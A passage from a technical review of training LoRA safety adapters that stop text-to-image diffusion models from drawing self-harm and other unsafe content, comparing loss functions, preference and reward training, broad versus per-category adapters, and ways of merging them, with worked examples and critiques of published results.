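L_match = ‖ε_θ(z_t, p_U) − ε*(z_t, p_S)‖²

Here z_t is a noisy latent at a random noise level. If the two predictions agreed at every step, the prompt for a cut arm would produce the same image that the base model generates for someone washing their arm.

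With this term alone, the adapter could also change what the model draws for safe prompts, since nothing in it says otherwise. A second term keeps those predictions where they were:

L_keep = ‖ε_θ(z_t, p) − ε*(z_t, p)‖², for safe prompts p

The total loss is L_match + λ · L_keep, where λ is the weight of L_keep. The safe prompts should include the twins, some ordinary captions and, above all, harmless requests close to the category, such as shaving, chopping vegetables and stitching a wound.

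The idea of training a model on a frozen copy's predictions comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, whose method is usually called ESD. It has no twin. The developer supplies only the name of the concept, c, and the target is

ε*(z_t, ∅) − η · (ε*(z_t, c) − ε*(z_t, ∅))

where ∅ is the empty prompt and η the strength. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so after training the model steers away from the concept without any help from the surrounding software. Training took 1,000 steps, with one partly denoised image per step.

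Kim and colleagues object that the empty prompt doesn't specify what to draw instead, so pushing "nudity" towards it can disturb related ideas such as "person". PAIR keeps ESD's formula but replaces the empty prompt with the safe twin. If, for one number in the latent, the frozen model predicts 0.20 with no prompt, 0.30 with the harmful prompt and 0.24 with the twin, then with η = 1 the three methods train towards quite different values.

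| Method | Target for the harmful prompt | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | ε*(∅) − η · (ε*(p_U) − ε*(∅)) | 0.10 |
| Noise matching | ε*(p_S) | 0.24 |
| PAIR | ε*(p_S) − η · (ε*(p_U) − ε*(p_S)) | 0.18 |

Noise matching is PAIR's formula with η set to zero. A higher η moves the target past the twin's prediction, which may help if some harm remains, but the target is then no longer a prediction for any real prompt. PAIR also gives the frozen model the two images as extra conditions, and finishes with a round of training on text alone so that the adapter works without the images.

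Kumari and colleagues came closest to plain noise matching. They replaced each concept with a broader one, such as a particular cat with "cat". To save memory, they used the partly trained model's prediction for the broader concept as the training target. A LoRA makes this shortcut unnecessary, because switching the adapter off gives the frozen model's prediction. In place of L_keep, they used the ordinary denoising loss on pictures of the broader concept. They also tried a cruder version that trained the model on cat pictures captioned with the particular cat's name, but the model learned more slowly and related concepts were harmed more.

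The methods also differ in the latents they train on. Kumari and colleagues add noise to the safe picture, PAIR adds it to the unsafe one, and ESD has the model generate a partial image from the harmful prompt. The first two are much faster because they need no generation during training. Using both pictures seems sensible for a category adapter, because a successful one will mostly encounter latents of safe scenes but must also correct images that have started to become unsafe.

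These methods may need work before they suit current models. When Xue and colleagues adapted ESD to FLUX.1-dev, the unsafe-image rate on I2P fell only from 24.7% to 23.1%, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image in ten attempts rose from 54.0% to 58.5%. ESD did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where it cut the unsafe-image rate from 45.7% to 35.9%.

### Preference training

AlignGuard uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models. DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. AlignGuard always treats the safe twin's picture x_S as the better output and the unsafe picture x_U as the worse one.

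A diffusion model can't easily report how likely it is to draw a given picture, so the method uses the denoising error instead. The error E is the size of the model's mistake when it predicts the noise in the picture, and a low error means that the picture fits what the model would draw for the prompt. For the harmful prompt p_U, the loss is

L_align = −log σ(−β · [(E(x_S) − E*(x_S)) − (E(x_U) − E*(x_U))])

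where E* is the frozen model's error, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant. Each inner bracket measures how far the error on one picture has moved since training began. The loss falls when the error on the safe picture drops relative to the error on the unsafe one.

Suppose both errors start at 0.10. Nothing has moved yet, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some training, the error on the safe picture is 0.08 and the error on the unsafe picture 0.12. With β = 50,

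(0.08 − 0.10) − (0.12 − 0.10) = −0.04

L_align = −log σ(50 × 0.04) = −log σ(2) = 0.13

The constant β controls how far the adapter may move from the base model. The strength of the training signal from a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(2) = 0.12 at this point, down from 0.5 at the start. A larger β makes the signal fade sooner. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), for example, uses β = 5,000 for DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. At that value, a difference of only 0.0004 between the two changes lowers the loss to 0.13.

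If β is too small, the model can fit the preference data at the expense of image quality. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes an SDXL model trained on human preferences with β = 250 as severely "reward-hacked", and uses one trained with β = 2,000 as its sound reference. But a good value for one loss may be wrong for another. *Linear-DPO* (2026) tests a modified version of the loss and gets its best results at 250 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 on SDXL. These works all train for pictures that people like, so a developer of a safety adapter should treat their values only as a starting point.

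L_align trains the model to depart from its prompt, and the model could start doing this with other prompts too. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second loss, L_con, which uses the same two pictures and the same preference but with the safe prompt p_S. This trains the model to draw the safe scene when the user asks for it. Unlike L_keep, L_con covers only the twins, and neither of AlignGuard's losses includes unrelated prompts, such as one for a bowl of fruit.

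Liu and colleagues trained each category adapter at rank 4 for 2,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They used batches of eight and accumulated gradients over 16 batches. On one Nvidia 5880 Ada card, training an adapter took about two hours for Stable Diffusion and about 18 hours for SDXL.

Language models usually refuse harmful requests. To see whether an image model should do something similar, Liu and colleagues replaced the safe picture in training with a black image or with the unsafe picture under a warning sign. They tested all the versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

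| Preferred picture for a harmful prompt | Unsafe-image rate |
|---|---|
| Black image | 21% |
| Warning sign over the unsafe picture | 16% |
| Safe twin | 7% |
| Safe twin, without L_con | 16% |

The safe twin was clearly the best target. A black frame is unlike anything the model normally draws, so learning to produce it probably requires a larger and less precise change to the weights. This version also did the most damage to ordinary images. The warning-sign version preserved ordinary images slightly better than the twin did, but its preferred picture is still mostly the unsafe one, so training partly rewards the model for drawing it.

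Dropping L_con hurt both safety and ordinary images. (The paper's text says that the image scores improved without it, but its table shows the opposite.)

The 7% rate is for all seven category adapters merged into one, and the other rows are presumably for merged models too. A single category adapter left between 14% and 23% of images unsafe on average across the categories, so a developer who trains only a self-harm adapter with these settings shouldn't expect a rate as low as 7%.

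### Training without image pairs

Building thousands of image pairs is tedious, and two other approaches avoid it.

Metric learning works on the vectors that represent the prompts. Kizitskyi and Turuta used it for their adapters on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They had the language model Llama 3.2 write a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, then trained the LoRA to move the vectors of harmful prompts towards those of the harmless prompts. Their loss, Subcenter ArcFace, measures the angle between a vector and the centre of its class and enforces a margin between classes. Each class can have several centres, which suits harmless prompts because they have no single subject. For the self-harm adapter, they moved only the vectors of self-harm prompts.

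This approach needs much less preparation, but the loss doesn't depend on any image, so it doesn't reflect cases where prompts with similar vectors lead to different images. The vector for a group of harmless prompts also contains little information about which scene to draw, so the result may resemble the user's request less than a twin would.

Reward-based training lets the model draw and then scores the results. SafeDiffusion-R1, which Kumar and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, gets its reward from a CLIP-type model. The method first averages the vectors of a few safe phrases and a few unsafe ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v that points towards safety. Training then repeats four steps:

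1. The model draws 16 images for a prompt.
2. If the prompt's text vector T points away from v, the method replaces it with T + 0.5 · v, scaled back to length 1.
3. Each image's reward r is the similarity between the image and this text vector.
4. The method computes (r − mean)/(standard deviation) within the 16 images, and makes the images with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely.

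Suppose four images get rewards of 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.32. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.046, so their scores are −1.1, −0.7, 0.2 and 1.5. Because each image is scored only against others in its group, prompts with unusually high or low rewards don't dominate the training. Kumar and colleagues also limit the size of each update and penalise drift from the earlier model.

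The change to the text vector affects only the reward. The model still receives the original harmful prompt and learns to generate a safer image from it. Kumar and colleagues trained on about 1,900 nudity prompts and more than 7,100 harmless ones about objects, colours and positions. NudeNet's detections on I2P fell from 646 to 31, and the unsafe-image rate also fell in every other category. This breadth is useful in a general safety adapter but makes the method a less obvious choice for an operator who wants to switch categories on and off separately.

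It also takes a lot of compute, about 72 GPU-hours for a full run, compared with two for one AlignGuard adapter, though on different hardware. Most of the extra compute goes to generating new images throughout training. This lets the model learn from its current mistakes, whereas AlignGuard's unsafe images all come from the model as it was before training.

The choice of reward determines what the model learns to draw. Han and Li (2026) warn in *ForceForget* that a reward for safety alone can lead to arbitrary pictures, because a safety classifier accepts any image that isn't unsafe. They add a second reward, for which a captioning model describes each generated image, a filter removes the sexual words, and the image scores higher if it matches the cleaned caption. Images that match a description of a clothed person get a further bonus. A self-harm version would need a classifier that recognises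 self-inflicted wounds. The developer should test the adapter with a different detector, since the model may have learned to exploit the mistakes of the classifier used in training.

### Deciding when to stop

A falling training loss doesn't show that the adapter works on new requests, so the developer needs to test it on prompts not used in training. Splitting the data by concept is best, because if "razor" prompts appear in both the training and test sets, the test mostly measures memorization. Liu and colleagues built such a test from 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts outside CoProV2, and AlignGuard cut the unsafe-image rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 41% to 6%.

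Every few hundred steps, the developer can save the adapter and generate images for the held-out self-harm prompts and a set of harmless ones, using the same seeds each time. Training should stop once the unsafe-image rate levels off, or earlier if the harmless images start to change noticeably. Kizitskyi and Turuta trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, but learning slowed after the seventh. Choosing the best of many saved versions slightly overstates its performance, so the final figure should come from a third set of prompts not used until then.

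Preference training can fail while its loss improves. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion-SDPO* that, with standard DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between the preferred and the rejected picture kept widening while the errors on both rose. In the earlier example, suppose the error on the safe picture rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the error on the unsafe one from 0.10 to 0.18. The difference between the changes is now −0.06, so the loss is 0.05. That is lower than 0.13, but the model draws the safe picture worse than it did before training. A developer can catch this by plotting the two errors separately.

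Fu and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the push away from the rejected picture whenever it would harm the preferred one. If g_S and g_U are the gradients of the two errors, they multiply the rejected picture's part of the update by

λ_safe = (1 − μ) · ‖g_S‖² / (g_S · g_U)

where μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. With g_S = (1, 0) and g_U = (2, 1), a plain DPO step moves the model by −g_S + g_U = (1, 1), which raises the error on the safe picture. With μ = 0, the multiplier is 1/2 and the step becomes (0, 0.5), which leaves that error unchanged to a first approximation. The full DPO step is harmless when g_S · g_U is zero or negative. The method worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and a transformer model, though Fu and colleagues tested it on general image preferences and not on safety.

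Other signs of failure show up in the pictures:

- The unsafe-image rate is close to zero, but the images are blurred or have no recognisable subject. Kumar and colleagues got this result when they only penalised similarity to unsafe prompts and gave the model nothing to aim for. Kumari and colleagues had a milder version of the problem when they simply maximised the training error on the unwanted concept, which spoiled related ones.
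- Every harmful prompt leads to nearly the same picture. Comparing the outputs in pairs can reveal this. On 2,100 pairs, Liu and colleagues measured the same average difference before and after training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.71), and a small fall on SDXL, from 0.62 to 0.59.
- Pictures of shaving, cooking or surgery lose their blades, or the people in them lose their arms. The safe prompts in training probably included too few of these scenes, or the twins changed too much.
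- The adapter blocks the training prompts but fails on synonyms or misspellings. It has probably learned the words instead of the content, so it needs more varied prompts or additional layers.
- The held-out unsafe-image rate stays high while the training loss keeps falling. If the unsafe images in the training set really are unsafe, the likely cause is that the adapter has memorised its pairs.

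## One broad adapter or one for each category

An operator that forbids seven kinds of content can train one broad adapter on all of them or a separate adapter for each category. The broad adapter is simpler to run, but category adapters let the operator change the rules for one category at a time, and each has a narrower task to learn. Category adapters may also make a model safer, but the published numbers are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

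### A self-harm adapter on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Kizitskyi and Turuta compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They split the prompts of I2P and Adversarial Nibbler into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and generated five images per prompt. A classifier scored how "NSFW" each image was.

| Model | Unsafe-image rate | Average "NSFW" score |
|---|---|---|
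| No adapter | 31% | 0.45 |
| Broad adapter | 16% | 0.21 |
| Self-harm adapter | 8% | 0.12 |

The researchers trained both adapters with the same loss, optimiser and settings, and concluded that category adapters work better. By their figures, the self-harm adapter leaves half as many unsafe images as the broad one.

But the self-harm adapter's 8% unsafe-image rate comes from self-harm prompts alone, while the broad adapter's 16% covers all categories. Kizitskyi and Turuta report reductions of 48% for the broad adapter and 74% for the self-harm adapter, both calculated from the same 31% starting rate. A base model's unsafe-image rate usually differs a lot between categories. If the classifier flagged only 16% of the base model's self-harm images, the self-harm adapter would have halved the rate, about the same reduction as the broad adapter achieved across all categories. A low starting rate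 is plausible because their two-label classifier may miss many wounds. Comparing the two adapters requires the broad adapter's rate on the same self-harm prompts.

Their other conclusions have less support. They write that category adapters outperform traditional filtering, but they didn't test a filter. They also say the self-harm adapter produces better-looking images, but they show only a few sample pictures and give no FID, CLIP score or other measure of image quality. Kizitskyi's master's thesis from the same year, *Дослідження методів сегментації та редагування зображень високої роздільної здатності*, lists FID among its planned measures, along with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person.

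The thesis also describes the adapter as a rank-16 LoRA in the CLIP text encoder. An adapter there changes the text embeddings that the image network receives, but not the network itself. Most safety adapters in this field change the denoising layers, so even a sound comparison of text-encoder adapters might not apply to them.

### Seven adapters on seven categories

Liu and colleagues ran a more informative test in AlignGuard, first posted in December 2024. They trained one adapter for each of I2P's seven categories on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested each on every category of CoProV2. They also trained a broad adapter on all the data, and merged the seven category adapters into one by keeping the version of each unit that most often had the strongest response to unsafe prompts.

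The table shows unsafe-image rates in percent. Each average is the plain mean of its row.

| Adapter | Hate | Harassment | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Shocking | Illegal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 48 | 54 | 59 | 54 | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Hate | 11 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Harassment | 17 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Violence | 18 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
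| Self-harm | 21 | 24 | 26 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Sexual | 18 | 19 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Shocking | 17 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 18 |
| Illegal | 17 | 14 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 12 | 18 |
| Broad | 17 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Seven merged | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

On self-harm prompts, the self-harm adapter left 25% of images unsafe, compared with 16% for the hate adapter. The self-harm adapter tied with the sexual adapter for the worst result on these prompts. If the 8,000 test prompts were spread evenly over the categories and each produced one image, chance variation in the test images would explain only about three points of the nine-point gap.

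The self-harm adapter was also the weakest on the other six categories, so the problem seems to be the adapter itself rather than a mismatch with the test prompts. Some of CoProV2's self-harm prompts describe injuries inflicted by someone else, which may have made training less effective. Random variation in training may also matter, since the table gives only one result per adapter. When Liu and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the rate rose and fell by several points without a clear pattern.

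Of the seven adapters, only those for hate and violence had the best result on their own category. On average, an adapter left 16.4% of images unsafe in the category it was trained for and 18.8% in the others. Adding any of these adapters lowered the unsafe-image rate by more than 30 points on average, and choosing the matching one lowered it by only about two more. Using the hate adapter for every prompt would have left 14.3% of images unsafe, compared with 16.4% when matching the adapter to each prompt.

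The self-harm adapter cut unsafe sexual images from 54% to 22%, which is a problem for an operator that wants separate controls. A service that permits adult content but forbids self-harm would lose much of the permitted content by switching on the adapter.

### The broad adapter and the merged one

Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.16 for the broad adapter, but the seven rates in its row average 0.196. Weighting the categories by size can't explain the difference, because the lowest rate is 0.16, for sexual prompts, and the average could be that low only if nearly all the prompts were sexual. Either the average or at least one of the rates must be a misprint. If the rates are right, the broad adapter did slightly worse than the category adapters did on average.

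The merged adapter clearly did best, with 7% of its images flagged as unsafe. The same detectors flagged 6% of images generated from harmless COCO captions, so the true unsafe-image rate may be lower than 7%. Liu and colleagues credit the specialised training, and argue that an adapter learns more easily what makes a scene violent or sexually explicit when it trains on a narrower range of images.

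Specialisation isn't the only difference between the two approaches. The seven category adapters had 2,000 training steps each, or 14,000 in total. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of steps for the broad adapter. If it also had 2,000, it trained on each pair only a seventh as often as the category adapters did. Merging could also help even if the adapters weren't specialised. Other ways of merging the same seven adapters left between 9% and 30% of images unsafe, so the merging method matters a great deal.

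Limited capacity in the broad adapter is a less likely explanation. The merged adapter has the same rank as each of the adapters it came from, so a single rank-4 adapter evidently has enough capacity to reach 7%. Training on all the data at once may still make those weights harder to find, and a higher rank could help.

### Why protection spreads

Liu and colleagues attribute the spread to features that harmful images share. Pictures of violence and self-harm often contain blood, so an adapter that learns to leave out blood reduces both. They also suggest that the hate adapter did well on sexual prompts because some of the hate prompts contain sexual slurs.

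The safe pictures used in training could have the same effect. CoProV2's safe prompts are meant to be "very positive" in every category, so each adapter may learn to replace grim scenes with cheerful ones. That would reduce all seven harms even if the categories didn't share bloody imagery. It would also make harmless pictures of a funeral or a battlefield memorial too cheerful, so testing such prompts would help separate the two explanations.

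SafeDiffusion-R1, the reward-trained LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.4, also reduced harmful content outside the category it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues used harmful training prompts about nudity only, but Q16 flagged a smaller share of I2P images in every category. The table also includes a version trained to avoid unsafe content without safe phrases as targets.

| Category | No adapter | SafeDiffusion-R1 | Without safe phrases |
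|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.2% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 30.7% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.0% | 40.4% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% |

Kumar and colleagues present this as generalisation to harms outside the training data. The training prompts didn't cover those harms, but the reward covered some of them. Its five safe phrases include "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", so it could have favoured images without gore or weapons even when the prompt was about nudity. The rates for shocking images, self-harm and violence fell by 63% to 75%, compared with about a third for harassment and illegal activity, which the phrases don't mention.

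Without the safe phrases, the protection extended much less to other harms. The overall rate rose from 18.1% to 33.4%, and the rates for harassment and illegal activity were no better than the base model's. However, this version suppressed nudity better, with 15 NudeNet detections instead of 31. Stronger suppression of the harm used in training can therefore come with weaker protection against other harms.

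An experiment in AlignGuard's supplement is consistent with this. Liu and colleagues tested a ready-made version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, from which ESD had erased nudity, on all seven categories of CoProV2. They found that 48% of its images were unsafe, compared with 51% for the unprotected model. ESD doesn't give the model a safe scene to draw in place of the erased concept. How far protection spreads to other categories seems to depend at least partly on what the model learns to draw, although these methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

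A general change in the model's pictures may also contribute. SafeDiffusion-R1 raised FID on COCO captions from 37 to 52. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated images. Whatever the cause, a model that draws everything differently may also draw fewer of the things Q16 flags.

### When one update has to do several jobs

The argument for separate adapters is that different harms need different corrections. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *PromptGuard* for soft prompts, which are trained vectors that the system appends to the user's prompt. They expect a single soft prompt for all harms to run out of capacity and to suffer from conflicting gradients, with examples from different categories pushing the same numbers in different directions during training.

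Yuan and colleagues therefore trained one vector each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content on Stable Diffusion and joined the four into one prompt, which left 5.8% of images unsafe. They could later add a vector for self-harm without retraining the others. They found that the four vectors combined cover more harms than one alone, but they didn't compare the combination with a jointly trained prompt of the same total length.

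Steering gives more direct evidence of a conflict. Xiang and colleagues broke down SLD's direction for all categories on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the sexual component had lost much of its strength. Some categories' directions pointed opposite ways, and their relationship changed during denoising.

A trained adapter is more flexible than a steering direction. Its weights are fixed, but its correction, BAx, depends on the layer's input x, so a prompt about self-harm and a prompt about nudity can get different corrections. At rank 4, however, all the categories have to share four input features.

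### Clusters inside a category

The same difficulty can arise within a single category. Self-harm includes cutting, overdoses and eating disorders, which look different. In *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary LoRA averages the corrections these subtypes need. It may then correct too little for some prompts and too much for others.

Suppose that each prompt needs a correction of a certain strength, and that half of the prompts need a strength of 1 and half a strength of 3. The best fixed strength is 2, which is wrong for every prompt, with an average squared error of 1. A method that recognises the two groups can give each one the right strength. In general, if the loss is quadratic,

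error of the best fixed update = variation within clusters + variation between clusters

Knowing the cluster removes only the variation between clusters.

To find the clusters in a category, Gong and colleagues build 1,000 harmful prompts from templates. They average the text encoder's vectors for the words in each prompt and compress the result to a shorter vector, z. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the prompts as a set of overlapping clouds, where cloud k has centre μ_k and spread Σ_k. They choose the number of clouds using a standard statistical criterion that balances goodness of fit against the number of clouds. For a new prompt, the mixture gives the probability that it belongs to each cloud.

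These probabilities always add up to one, so even "a bowl of fruit" would appear to belong somewhere. Gong and colleagues therefore add a gate that depends on the prompt's distance from the nearest cloud:

d_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

r(z) = the smallest value of d_k(z)/τ_k

g(z) = σ((1 − r(z))/0.2)

The radius τ_k is set to contain 90% or 95% of the training prompts in the cloud, depending on the category, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A prompt at the edge has r = 1 and a gate value of 0.5. If a request for a cut arm had r = 0.5, the gate would be 0.92 and the adapter would run at nearly full strength. If a request for chopped onions had r = 1.5, the gate would be 0.08.

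The update to layer l is

ΔW_l(z) = g(z) · B_l · C_l(z) · A_l

where A_l and B_l are the usual LoRA matrices. The new part is the core, C_l(z), a small square matrix that a network generates from the prompt's cluster probabilities. In an ordinary LoRA, the core would be the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Here it is the identity plus a correction:

C_l(z) = I + 0.5 · R̂_l(z)

The core lets the adapter combine its features differently for each cluster. Suppose that A turns an input into the two features (2, 1). An ordinary LoRA passes (2, 1) to B, but with a core whose rows are (1, 0.3) and (0, 1), B receives (2.3, 1). The change stays modest because the matrix R̂ has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most 1. Gong and colleagues use rank 8 for the harm categories, where the identity matrix has a norm of 2.83. The correction is at most about 18% of that,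 so most of the update is the same for all the clusters.

They train the adapter by noise matching, with safe twins written by a language model.

### Results for each category

Gong and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 images per I2P category and Q16 as the detector. Prototype-Guided, a concept erasure method from 2026, was the strongest competitor.

| Category | Clusters | No protection | Prototype-Guided | Gaussian Core LoRA |
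|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 3 | 21.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Harassment | 3 | 19.3% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Illegal activity | 4 | 19.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Self-harm | 4 | 35.0% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Sexual | 4 | 55.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Shocking | 4 | 41.8% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Violence | 5 | 39.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Average | – | 33.1% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 7.95% over the best competitor. The absolute difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about 11 images out of 2,800, which chance could easily produce. The advantage on ordinary pictures is larger, with an FID of 22.6 on COCO captions against 26.5. The result of zero for sexual content should be checked with another detector, because Q16 detected only about a tenth of the confirmed explicit images in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

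The comparison with an ordinary LoRA is more relevant to the choice between broad and narrow adapters.

| Version | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Each prompt assigned to one cluster | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Cluster probabilities, but features only rescaled | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Full method | 0.0% | 5.5% |

On violence, the most varied category, the full method left about 22 unsafe images out of 400, while the ordinary LoRA left 61. This gap is too large to be due to chance in the test images. Using three clusters for violence instead of five raised the unsafe rate from 5.5% to 7.8%, and using seven was no better than using five.

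Gong and colleagues also checked whether the clusters matter to training or only group similar wording. For each prompt, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training would move the LoRA weights. The average cosine similarity between two prompts' gradients was 0.21 within a cluster and 0.06 between clusters for violence, and 0.24 and 0.12 for sexual content. Prompts from different clusters would therefore move the weights in largely unrelated directions, but not in opposite ones on average. That fits the idea of limited capacity better than the idea that the gradients cancel out.

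The method also works on FLUX, not only on the older Stable Diffusion design. Gong and colleagues put the adapter in the FLUX blocks where text and image exchange information. They tested it on three sets of sexual and violent prompts built to defeat protection, and the unsafe-image rates fell from 44.8% to 9.8%, from 68.3% to 15.5%, and from 34.5% to 18.0%.

Gong and colleagues didn't run the seven harm adapters together. Each result in the category table comes from a separate edited model, and the FID is an average over the seven models. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also didn't test one category's adapter on another category. An operator that needs all seven can't tell from these figures how safe the combination would be or how much it would damage ordinary pictures. Small gate errors could add up. If each gate wrongly opened for 2% of harmless prompts and the errors were unrelated,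 at least one of the seven would open for about 13% of them.

The design might suit a single broad adapter just as well. Gong and colleagues used one adapter with 30 clusters to erase 50 celebrities, and another with 22 clusters to erase 50 artists' styles. An adapter trained on all seven harm categories would have a similar structure, with clusters replacing the policy's category boundaries, but they haven't reported testing one.

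### A fair comparison

Kizitskyi and Turuta could easily fix their experiment by running the unprotected model, the broad adapter and the self-harm adapter on the same self-harm prompts, with the same seeds and a detector that recognises wounds.

AlignGuard's result needs new training runs, with equal data and equal numbers of trainable weights. Seven rank-4 adapters have as many weights as one rank-28 adapter. Using AlignGuard's training settings, a fair test could include these versions:

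| Version | Training data for each adapter | Adapters | Rank | Steps per adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | All pairs | 1 | 28 | 14,000 |
| By category | The pairs from one category | 7 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Random split | A random seventh of all pairs | 7 | 4 | 2,000 |

The random split separates the effect of specialisation from the effect of merging. If seven adapters trained on random sevenths of the data performed as well after merging as the seven category adapters, the categories would have contributed nothing. Adding seven rank-4 updates gives an update of rank 28 at most, so the finished models would also be comparable in size. AlignGuard's merging method produces a rank-4 adapter, so the fair comparison is with a rank-4 broad adapter trained for 14,000 steps.

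Evaluators should test every version on the same prompts from all seven categories, and on harmless prompts that resemble them, such as ones about surgery, shaving and funerals. They should report a rate for each category, because an average can hide a weak self-harm adapter. They should also train each version several times, because the differences between runs may be as large as the differences between methods.

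AlignGuard takes about two hours for 2,000 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At that speed, running all three versions once would take roughly 42 hours on one graphics card.

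## Running several adapters on one model

An operator with seven category adapters still needs a way to use them together. The simplest is to add up their updates, so that a layer with weights W computes

W x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + … + B₇A₇x

Adding the seven adapters together takes no further training. But each one learned its correction on a model without the other six, so the combination can be less safe, or produce worse images, than expected from their separate results. Researchers call this interference.

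### How two updates interfere

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the operator adds two rank-1 adapters.

| Adapter | A (what it responds to) | B (what it adds) |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.3) |
| Self-harm | (0, 1) | (−0.4, −0.3) |

For the input (1, 1), both adapters respond with a strength of 1, and the total correction is (−0.6, 0.3) + (−0.4, −0.3) = (−1.0, 0). The first output moves further than it would with either adapter alone. If that output affects how much red the picture contains, the model may remove the blood and also fade a red dress. The second output doesn't move, although either adapter alone would have changed it. For the input (1, 0), the self-harm adapter adds nothing and there is no interference, so the problem depends on the prompt.

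Averaging the updates prevents the overshoot but weakens each one. The correction in the example becomes (−0.5, 0). With seven adapters, each applies at a seventh of its strength, so a correction that only one of them makes almost disappears.

*LILAC* (2026), which combines adapters that teach a model to draw particular people, gives a common measure of interference:

χ₁₂ = ‖(B₁A₁)ᵀ(B₂A₂)‖

Here it is 0.15. It would be zero if the two corrections were perpendicular, for example if the self-harm adapter added (−0.2, −0.4). Each correction would then keep its full size along its own direction. Separately trained adapters don't automatically end up perpendicular. *LILAC* reports an average overlap of 0.106 between the adapters for different people, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1, against 0.020 for random adapters of the same size.

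Safety adapters may overlap more. Each of AlignGuard's category adapters reduced unsafe images in all seven categories, so they probably make some of the same corrections. Adding the adapters together would apply those corrections several times. The adapters could also make opposing corrections, as the steering directions for different harms could.

### Merging with Co-Merge

Liu and colleagues avoid the sum altogether. Their merging method for AlignGuard, Co-Merge, builds one adapter by taking each neuron from only one of the seven. It works as follows:

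1. Pick 100 unsafe prompts from the training data, spread evenly over the categories.
2. Run every prompt through the model once with each adapter, loading one adapter at a time.
3. For each prompt and each neuron, find the adapter in which that neuron has the largest activation, ignoring the sign, and give that adapter a point.
4. For each neuron, copy the weights from the adapter with the most points.

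Take three adapters with four neurons each, and ten prompts. On a prompt about a street fight, neuron 1 has an activation of 0.9 in the violence adapter, −0.6 in the self-harm adapter and 0.1 in the sexual adapter. The violence adapter gets the point. After all ten prompts, the count might look like this:

| Neuron | Violence | Self-harm | Sexual | Copied from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Violence |
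| 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | Self-harm |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Sexual |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Violence |

The merged adapter has four neurons, like each of the originals, and no neuron receives two corrections that could cancel or compound each other. But the count can be crude. Neuron 4, for example, comes from the violence adapter even though that adapter responded most strongly to only four of the ten prompts. The count also doesn't measure how much stronger a response is, so an adapter with slightly larger activations everywhere could supply every neuron and exclude the other categories. A copied neuron may also have been trained to work with neurons in its original adapter that the merged adapter replaces with neurons from another.

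Liu and colleagues assume that different harms involve different neurons, for example some for blood and others for bare skin. Their results fit this only partly, because the hate adapter cut unsafe self-harm images from 59% to 16%. It couldn't have done this if the neurons were fully separate.

Co-Merge was compared with four general merging methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Model Soups averages the weights, and Task Vectors adds up the weight changes from fine-tuning. TIES drops small changes, chooses the dominant sign for each weight and averages only the changes with that sign. Git Re-Basin reorders the neurons of one model to match another's before combining them.

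| Merging method | Unsafe-image rate on CoProV2 | FID on COCO | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Git Re-Basin | 30% | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task Vectors | 25% | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Model Soups | 14% | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| TIES | 9% | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

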